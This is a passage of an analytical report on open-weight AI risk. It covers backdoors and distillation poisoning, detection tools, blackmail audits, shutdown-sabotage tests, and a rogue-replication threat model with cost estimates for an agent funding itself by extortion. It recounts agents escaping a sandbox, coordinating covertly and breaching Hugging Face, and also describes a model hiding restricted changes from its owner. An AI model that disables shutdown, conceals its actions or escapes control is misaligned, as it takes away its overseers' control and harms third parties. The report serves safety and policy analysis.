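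The estimate above is too optimistic if the model can recognise tests. If it recognised 60 percent of its developer's tests and always behaved well in those, only 4,000 of 10,000 tests could reveal a failure. The chance of missing the one-in-100,000 failure would rise from 90 to 96 percent. If it recognised every test, more testing of the same kind would be useless.

Hidden misalignment is also hard to detect in hosted models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra and concluded that, because the model so often noticed it was being tested, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, as Transformer reported. OpenAI wrote that if the model covertly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it". However, the developer of a hosted model can monitor it in real use and act on what it finds.

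Testers can also miss a flaw if they check only whether a model's answers are correct. GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by reproducing memorised code that Irregular had forbidden it to use. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting the result that training rewards by breaking a rule that was the point of the task. The finding shows that the model has this tendency, but Help Net Security gives no figure for how often it happened. Irregular also warned that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the rule-breaking, which is a risk for anyone who trains a downloaded copy on tasks marked only for correctness.

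### How a flaw passes to other models

People usually modify open weights after their release. Within two weeks of GLM-5.3's release, users had published dozens of modified versions. Most were compressed copies, which would probably keep any flaw in the original.

Fine-tuning can weaken a flaw without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a planted backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's private instructions when the input's length met a certain condition. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55 percent accuracy, against 91.68 percent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a company checking its performance on that task would have had no reason for suspicion. This result covers one backdoor and one task, and others could give higher or lower rates.

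Users also merge models, often by averaging the weights of two or more. If two models were trained from the same flawed base, their average keeps the base in full and averages only the changes from later training. If only one of the two models has the flaw, the merged model gets half of the weight change that produced it. Half is probably enough to preserve some backdoors but not others.

Distillation can pass on behaviour without copying any weights. Sumit and colleagues taught "teacher" models from three open-weight families to refuse ordinary requests whenever the meaningless string "tq" appeared. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller "student" using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. When "tq" always came at the end of the request, the students refused 95 to 97 percent of the requests containing it. When it appeared at random places, the refusal rate depended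 heavily on the model family.

| Model family | Teacher, trigger at random places | Student, trigger at random places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 96% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 | 100% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 79% |

Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-request backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone, without a teacher, and refused 87 to 93 percent of the time. Only the Qwen student, the smallest, needed a teacher. It refused about 10 percent of the time without one, 62 percent after training on the teacher's text, and 95 percent when it also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. Someone distilling a hosted model usually gets only text, while anyone with the weights can use the full probabilities. At least in this case, open weights would have made the backdoor transfer more completely.

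An auditor cannot assume a student's flaw matches its teacher's. The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a request, but their students responded only when it came at the end. Students trained on randomly placed triggers also refused 26 percent of requests containing other odd strings, compared with 14 percent for their teachers. Sumit and colleagues therefore advise testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions.

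In that experiment, the distillation data contained the trigger. Earlier work found that backdoors with rare triggers do not transfer to the student model otherwise, but that an attacker can get around this by building the trigger from words that are common in the data. Benchmark scores are of little use for detecting these backdoors, since *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that backdoored Llama teachers performed about as well as clean ones.

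A student model can inherit traits from its teacher even when nothing in the teacher's outputs refers to them. Sumit and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues that observed this when teacher and student shared a base model. Screening the teacher's outputs for bad content would not prevent this. Such inheritance is most relevant to families of open-weight models, because models built from the same downloaded weights share a base.

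### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI said it would look for the cause and keep the same base model for later versions, with further training that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

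OpenAI decided against this release even though it could have monitored, patched or withdrawn the model afterwards. The same test results should be a stronger reason for a developer not to publish a model's weights. But OpenAI caught these flaws because they were common enough to appear in its tests, so its decision is not evidence that tests would catch rare or planted flaws.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The problem remained in the new model. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested. OpenAI accepted these flaws,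 but it can still correct the model.

### What outsiders can find in published weights

Defenders of open weights reply that publishing them lets outsiders find hidden flaws. This is a strong argument, because some of the most promising methods work on the weights or on the model's internal calculations. In his talk, Casper said it was hard to overstate how beneficial this research access is. He and his co-authors credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research on near-frontier models possible.

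Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, searches a model for backdoor triggers without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained to activate only on the exact trigger.

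Other methods give partial information about hidden behaviours. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a public copy of the sleeper-agent experiment, in which a marker announcing deployment sets off the behaviour. The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most likely triggers, but none of them set off the behaviour, so a person would still have to work out the exact trigger from these phrases. Researchers have also trained simple detectors, called probes, on a model's internal activity. In controlled sleeper-agent models, the probes almost perfectly distinguished cases where the model was about to misbehave from ordinary ones, even when the researchers had not used the trigger to build them.

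None of these methods can certify that a model is clean, but together they give outsiders a reasonable chance of finding a crude backdoor. Owners may also be able to repair their own copies, since one training method improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But finding a backdoor does not repair anyone else's copy, and a researcher who publishes a working trigger also gives it to people who would exploit copies that nobody has updated.

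### What independent audits have found

Most audits of open-weight models have tested their behaviour without searching their weights. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 with a version of a fictional scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. He ran K3 on Moonshot's service with reasoning on, then ran the official weights on another company's servers with reasoning off, and compared K3 with three other models.

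| Model and set-up | Chose blackmail | Said that it was a test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's service | 4% | 69–100%, depending on the count |
| Kimi K3, published weights | 22–26% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 61% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's result is the most alarming, and hosting does not explain it, because its weights are public too. In two other scenarios, K3 never chose to leak secrets or let someone die. But it named the research behind the blackmail test in 42 of 100 transcripts, which makes its low figures hard to trust. Recognising the test did not reliably prevent misbehaviour, since K3 blackmailed in about a quarter of runs on the published weights, usually while saying that it was in a test.

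Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning together, so the effect of each is unclear from his figures. The audit is also self-published and has one named author, though he made the logs public. It still supports the defenders' case. In one test, Moonshot's service refused 70 percent of harmless requests, mostly because of its filter, while the published weights refused only 4 percent. An outsider with access only to the hosted service would therefore have measured mostly the filter.

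Government testers at CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored when it answered in Chinese. Testers working in only one language could miss built-in behaviour like this, which changes with the input. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was partly reassuring, because the model seemed more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to hijacking, in which hostile text that an agent reads takes control of it.

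Agarwal published his audit on 10 August 2026, two weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights. British and American government testers had examined K3's hacking ability in the days before the release, but, as he points out, no one had examined its alignment. Moonshot could have let auditors test the unfiltered model during those days, when it could still retrain the model before anyone else had the weights. A few auditors would find less than the thousands of people who can study a public model, so later research would still be needed, but early access would give the developer the most obvious findings in time to act on them.

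## Autonomous agents that no developer can stop

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses each step itself as it works towards a goal. It can act for days without anyone reading what it does. If it runs on downloaded weights, it might keep going after its owner or the authorities have decided to stop it.

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, described a scenario for this danger that it called rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves to new computers, earn the money to pay for them and evade attempts to shut them down. By mid-2026 METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents working inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without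 any person knowing, and that they might have had a reason to.

### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent that keeps running against people's wishes needs five things:

1. Weights. Without its own copy, an agent stops when the developer switches off the model.
2. Computers. It has to rent machines that can run the weights, break into them or use its owner's.
3. Money. Renting takes an income and an account that a cloud company will accept.
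4. Persistence. It has to save its notes, restart after crashes and survive the loss of any one machine.
5. Avoidance of shutdown. Its owner, a cloud company, a hacked firm or the police may all try to switch it off.

An agent running on open weights doesn't have to escape from a developer, because it can download a fresh copy of its weights from a public website. An agent running on a hosted model would have to steal its weights from a developer that guards them. Open weights also help an agent persist, since it needs to back up only its notes and instructions, which are tiny compared with a terabyte of weights.

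The second step is an ordinary commercial transaction. CAISI rented cloud processors to run DeepSeek V4 for its own tests, and other customers who can pay can do the same.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself, and success rates on these tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings, so they are weak evidence of how long a copy would last on the open internet.

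A 60 percent success rate on single tasks would also give an agent only about an 8 percent chance of completing all five steps, if that rate applied to each step and the steps were independent. If the weights were already public, the agent would need to complete only four steps, and its chance would be 13 percent. Publication would make a much larger difference if the weights were hard to steal. If the agent had a 1 percent chance of getting them out of a guarded data centre, its overall chance would be 0.13 percent, and publication would multiply that by 100. Repeated attempts would raise all of these chances.

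There is less evidence on open-weight models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses self-replication as one of five dangers. According to Ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג*, Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro at DeepSeek's request and found that the model had only a limited ability to self-replicate but resisted being shut down in some cases.

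### Tests of shutdown

Palisade Research, a safety firm, ran the best-known early test of whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down in May 2025. It gave models a series of easy maths problems and told them to allow a shutdown if a message announced one. Most models complied every time, but three OpenAI models sometimes altered the shutdown script and kept working, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*.

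In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran a similar test on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, a version of one of the leading open-weight models. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the model worked through maths problems on a simulated Linux computer until it received a warning that the next problem would trigger a script to end its work. It could accept this or change the script.

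| Model | What the tester told it | Runs in which it disabled the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Allow the shutdown | 7 of 100 |
| OpenAI codex-mini (2025) | Allow the shutdown | 12 of 100 |
| OpenAI o4-mini (2025) | Allow the shutdown | 1 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 (2026) | Allow the shutdown | 2.56% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 (2026) | Only that shutdown was coming | 39% |

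One run in 39 would give 2.56 percent, so Fangcun's sample may have been small. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* also reports Fangcun's caution that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several respects.

The gap between 39 and 2.56 percent came from a single instruction. A company that hosts a model can add that instruction to every customer's session. With downloaded weights, each operator has to remember to add it, and an operator who wants an agent that resists being stopped can leave it out.

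Neither test is evidence that a model wants to survive. Palisade suspected that training on maths and coding had accidentally rewarded models for getting around obstacles, and Fangcun's researchers said their result did not mean the model was consciously avoiding shutdown. Disabling a script is also a small part of the fifth step, because the owner can still turn off the machine. Two of Fangcun's other findings matter more for an owner's control. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere. In other trials, it changed settings to get past a restriction and then restored them, so an owner who checked only at the end might have noticed nothing.

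### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went much further, outside any simulation. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full capability. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

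Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July they found a way to leave messages for one another in the internal service that supplied them with software, and used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. On 11 July they ran their own commands on the company's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.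 According to OpenAI, they eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The attack had a narrow purpose. The agents could already produce answers to their tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

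Wijk and his colleagues, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers wrote that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report. The two accounts agree on the main events, but outsiders depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to show.

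The incident is mixed evidence about the five steps. The agents showed persistence and coordination, and they broke into other companies' computers, but they did not fund themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions no copying of the model's weights, and the agents kept running on OpenAI's processors. By the morning of 12 July many of their runs had ended, including those of every agent that Wijk and colleagues had identified as a central coordinator, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. Some agents had risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is the opposite of what an agent trying to survive would do.

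### What critics make of it

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who disclaim any special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say the agents learned these tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured sandbox, and intentionally switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. They argue that misuse by people is a far more obvious risk, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

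Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, also played down malice. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it mapped what it could do. One of the outside investigators was more alarmed, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The critics are probably right about motive, since everything the agents did served a test score. But their argument is less reassuring about open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can recreate the conditions they blame, on purpose or through carelessness. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, also took part in the attack once its usual safeguards were off. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than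 a hundredfold. OpenAI was judging its own product, but even a tenfold drop would be large. Those protections are not in the weights, so anyone running a downloaded model would have to build them.

### Containment with and without the weights

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in July that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems before knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the activity to the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's response from then on depended mostly on holding the only copies of the model.

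| What OpenAI did | Who could do it for agents on downloaded weights |
|---|---|
| Stopped the evaluation and cut the test machines' internet access (from 20 July) | The agents' operator, or the company renting out the computers |
| Shut down the model family's workloads and locked the weights (by 23 July) | Nobody, because many people hold copies |
| Stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives (25 July) | Nobody |
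| Removed accounts the agents had created and closed their message channels | Each affected service, on its own systems |
| Told Hugging Face which credentials the agents held | Anyone who found the agents' records |
| Paused part of the training of its newest models | The developer, with no effect on published copies |

Although OpenAI had the only copies of the model, it found one more version still running on 29 July, six days after it had reported everything shut down. With open weights, investigators would have to look for an unknown number of copies on strangers' machines.

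OpenAI also had chances to act much earlier. In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. OpenAI's control of the weights therefore did very little to protect Hugging Face until 20 July, though after that date it allowed OpenAI to end all use of the model.

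### Whether a copy could pay its own way

An agent that nobody supports can keep running only if

earnings per hour > computing cost per hour

An agent running on Kimi K3 would need two rented machines, which together cost $32 an hour, or $768 a day. It would struggle to earn that through honest online work, because anyone can download the same model and sell the same work, and this competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. The agent would also have to find customers and get paid without a legal identity.

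Crime could pay more. Suppose the agent breaks into small firms and demands money. If each attempt takes h hours of the machines' time, costs c dollars an hour and succeeds with probability p, and a fraction q of the victims pay, the computing cost of one payment is

h × c ÷ (p × q)

If h = 5, c = 32 and q = 1 in 20, which are assumptions, and p = 1 in 10, K3's success rate on the simulated company network, then each payment costs the agent 5 × 32 ÷ 0.005 = $32,000 in computing. The agent profits only if the average payment is larger than that. The true value of p is very uncertain. At 45 percent the break-even payment falls to about $7,100, and at 1 percent it rises to $320,000. Running eight attempts at once on the same machines would divide each figure by eight if the attempts did not slow down. On these assumptions an agent might break even against careless firms, but with little margin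 for error.

Shutdowns add another cost. If replacing a lost set of machines costs $1,000 in new accounts, deposits and idle time, and the agent earns $10 an hour more than it spends, it has to run for 100 hours between shutdowns to break even. Cloud companies could therefore make such agents run out of money without finding every copy, as long as they usually closed the accounts within four days.

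An agent running on stolen computers would not have to pay rent for them, but few victims own a dozen data-centre processors, and a firm that does would probably notice the unauthorised use. A model with 27 billion parameters could run on many more stolen machines, but it would be much worse at stealing them.

### Agents that people set loose

These sums don't limit an agent whose owner pays the bills. A criminal group or a government can supply computers, bank accounts and identities, and restart the agent whenever someone shuts it down. AISI put the cost of a full GLM-5.2 run on its simulated network at $46, so 1,200 runs would cost about $55,000, which many criminal groups could afford. The swarm would be as large as the one at OpenAI, but its agents would be much less able.

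That difference in ability may not last. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind on long attacks, one would match OpenAI's July model around February 2027. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the danger as industry-wide, but the measured lag supports its forecast.

An agent that someone deliberately sets loose will probably appear sooner than one that supports itself. Its owner could still lose control of it. An owner might give an agent money and a broad goal, then lose interest or go to prison, leaving it running until the money runs out.

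*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nobody has a plan for what to do if people lose control of an open model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had replied to an earlier version of this criticism. He said that hosted models would by then be so far ahead of open ones that whoever controlled them could detect and stop attackers using open models. His example was a terrorist group building a biological weapon, and he said he was not confident in this argument.

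His answer depends on a very large lead and on surveillance that no government now has. Today's lead is only months, and for now cloud companies and victims have to stop these agents. Hugging Face did so in July, but it is a technology company with its own security team, and most small firms have nobody watching for intruders.

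## Export controls, AI law and the race between developers

Governments, like cloud companies and victims, can act against a dangerous model. They restrict the chips that developers train on, decide who may use some models, ask for tests and fine companies that break the rules. Most of these powers work through orders to a developer, so they become much less effective once other people have copies of the model. Releasing weights may also change how hard developers race each other, and so how much time the leaders can spend on safety.

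### What the law can reach before and after download

| Rule | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips | Slow the training of new models and the running of existing ones | Slow the training of the next model, but barely affect people running this one |
| Limits on access | The developer can cut off a customer or a country | Only cloud companies and download sites can turn people away |
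| Testing duties | The developer can act on the results at any time | The developer can act on the results only before publication |
| Fines | Push the developer to fix the model | Push the developer to take care beforehand, but miss anonymous people who modify it |
| Withdrawal orders | Can end all use | Remove the official copy and some mirrors |

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the places in the supply chain that most users have to pass through. Since January 2025 the United States has tried controlling three of these chokepoints, namely model weights, access to hosted models, and chips.

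### The US control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It included the first US export controls on AI models, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS would normally have granted licences for 18 friendly countries and territories and refused them for the rest of the world.

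The rule did not cover published weights, because US export law does not apply to software and technology that are public. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the threshold would have risen as developers published more advanced models. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, companies could have freely exported any closed model trained with fewer.

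This makes some sense, because guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But the rule used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability, and a developer can use a great many operations to train a mediocre model. Releasing the weights of one such model could have lifted the controls on closed models that were much more dangerous.

Models built from published weights were also exempt, unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so it would not end the exemption.

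The rule never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. The control on weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

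### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government later restricted hosted models while the old rule went unenforced. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. These accounts confirm the outline of Nolan's story.

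The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cybersecurity tasks, including finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. On 26 June Reuters reported that certain trusted US organisations could regain access to Mythos 5 from 28 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity.

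To exclude foreign customers, the order cut off American ones too, but it took effect at once and the government could reverse it after 18 days. The government acted because of one possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, yet the same law does not cover published weights, even though anyone can remove their safeguards.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had long advised that providing computing power is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A company could make a similar argument about a hosted model, which sends users answers but not the weights.

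### Voluntary tests that leave out open weights

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. On 4 August officials told AI companies at a closed meeting that the reviews would not include open-weight models. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, presented this as a decision about Chinese developers. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, described a general exemption for open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials were considering adding open-weight models later. The reports all rely on anonymous sources, and the administration has not published the framework.

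The exemption means that the programme reviews only models that developers could correct later. It removed no legal duty, because the reviews are voluntary, and the government can still test open-weight models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3 in September.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a light approach, saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Amodei, who published a post on open weights in July, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Tech Policy Press, a policy journal, takes a middle position, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but arguing that their developers, like others, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

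### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models, even open-weight ones, must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

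These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. That is about twice the European threshold, so at least some Chinese open-weight models should fall under the stricter duties. Fines could be difficult to collect from a company with no staff or assets in Europe, though such a company might still comply to keep European customers for its hosted service.

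The Act has much less effect once a model's weights are published. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that does not remove copies from private machines. The Act's duties also fall on the model's provider, and under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 7 × 10^24. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who does this and uploads the result would not normally count as a provider. The American rule of January 2025 had the same gap, because it also measured modifications by the compute they used, and the most dangerous modifications need little.

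*Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can remove by fine-tuning. It predates enforcement of the Act, so it could not consider how the Commission uses its new powers. The Act could help most before a developer releases a model's weights. If the Commission interpreted the duty to test as covering hostile fine-tuning, developers would have a financial reason to run the worst-case tests that almost none of them now publish.

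### China's draft licences for weights

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose second version came out in September 2025, warns that flaws in a base model can pass to models built from it. The framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own.

A later proposal would have legal force. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published draft rules that would require a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

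- its training took at least 10^26 operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October
- it has at least two trillion parameters, as four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3
- it ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations, which could mean overall ability, number of requests, safety or training efficiency

Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft controls would not cover access through websites, apps and APIs. The draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June, which restricted a hosted model. The Chinese design suits open weights better, because a licence can prevent a model from spreading only if the developer must get it before publishing the weights. Safety is only part of the purpose, and ChinaTalk counts the controls on frontier models among those that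 mainly protect intellectual property.

The draft would not apply to weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules are final. Moonshot released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 11 days before the public consultation closed, though there is no evidence that the draft influenced the date. Developers could also avoid the parameter limit by building smaller models that perform as well as larger ones. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model released on 23 November, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. A model of that size would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten.

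It is also unclear whether posting weights on a public website would count as an export. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, and the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to open publication.

### Regulating chips, hosts and users

Once weights are public, a government can still regulate the chips that run them, the companies that host them and the people who use them.

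Chinese developers have been renting Nvidia processors in other countries' data centres, which gives them computing power without importing the hardware. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule would keep companies from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions.

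Moonshot reportedly uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. That is about 27 times the limit, so the rule could seriously slow the development of its next model. But the recommended set-up for running Kimi K3 has 16 chips, about 2 percent of the limit. Such a rule therefore affects which open-weight models exist next year but does not restrict the use of models that people can already download.

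Rules on use are better aimed at the companies that host models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, recommends acting through the firms that provide access to models. A government could require cloud companies that serve open-weight models to screen requests for help with biological weapons, as some developers of hosted models already do. It could also require companies to check the identity of anyone who rents enough processors to run one of the largest models. These rules would hinder individuals and small groups, most of whom cannot buy the hardware to run the largest models themselves. They would not affect someone running a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming computer, a state with its own machines or a host in a country without similar rules.

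Laws against hacking and weapons development apply whichever model someone uses. Downloaded weights make these laws harder to enforce, because the developer has no records to give the police. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that export controls do not help with crimes committed within the country. It adds that controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access.

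The law therefore has the most influence just before publication, when one company is responsible for the only copy and can still change its decision. Of the measures described here, only the EU AI Act and the Chinese draft apply at that stage.

### Whether publication speeds up the race

A leading developer can spend time on safety only while its rivals are not close behind. A company with a six-month lead could spend two months on extra tests and still be four months ahead. If published weights cut its lead to two months, the same tests would use up the whole lead, and the company would be tempted to skip them.

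Rivals can use published weights to catch up. They can continue training the published model instead of paying to pre-train their own, and GLM-5.3 showed how much two months of further training can add to an existing base model. They can study the model's design, which is visible in the weights even when the training data and code stay secret. They can also use the model to generate training data for their own, without needing an account that the developer could ban.

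The size of this effect depends on how the published model compares with what rivals already have. The best American open-weight model in the November comparison scored 31 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so another American release at that level would be little use to Moonshot. Publishing Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, would give every other developer a much better base than its own. Chinese releases help developers who are further behind more than they help OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have stronger models, so they probably do little to intensify the race among those three.

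Open weights might even slow the race. The article in Truth on the Market is partly a reply to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. If he is right, releasing weights shortens the leaders' advantage but also slows progress at the frontier, and the slower progress would leave more time for safety work.

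According to the article, Ball misunderstands how markets create value. A little evidence supports Ball. The Straits Times reported that the release of Kimi K3 shook investors' confidence in the American lead and raised questions about spending on data centres. But investors' doubts do not show that projects have been cancelled, and the leading American companies have not stopped building new models.

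### Distillation

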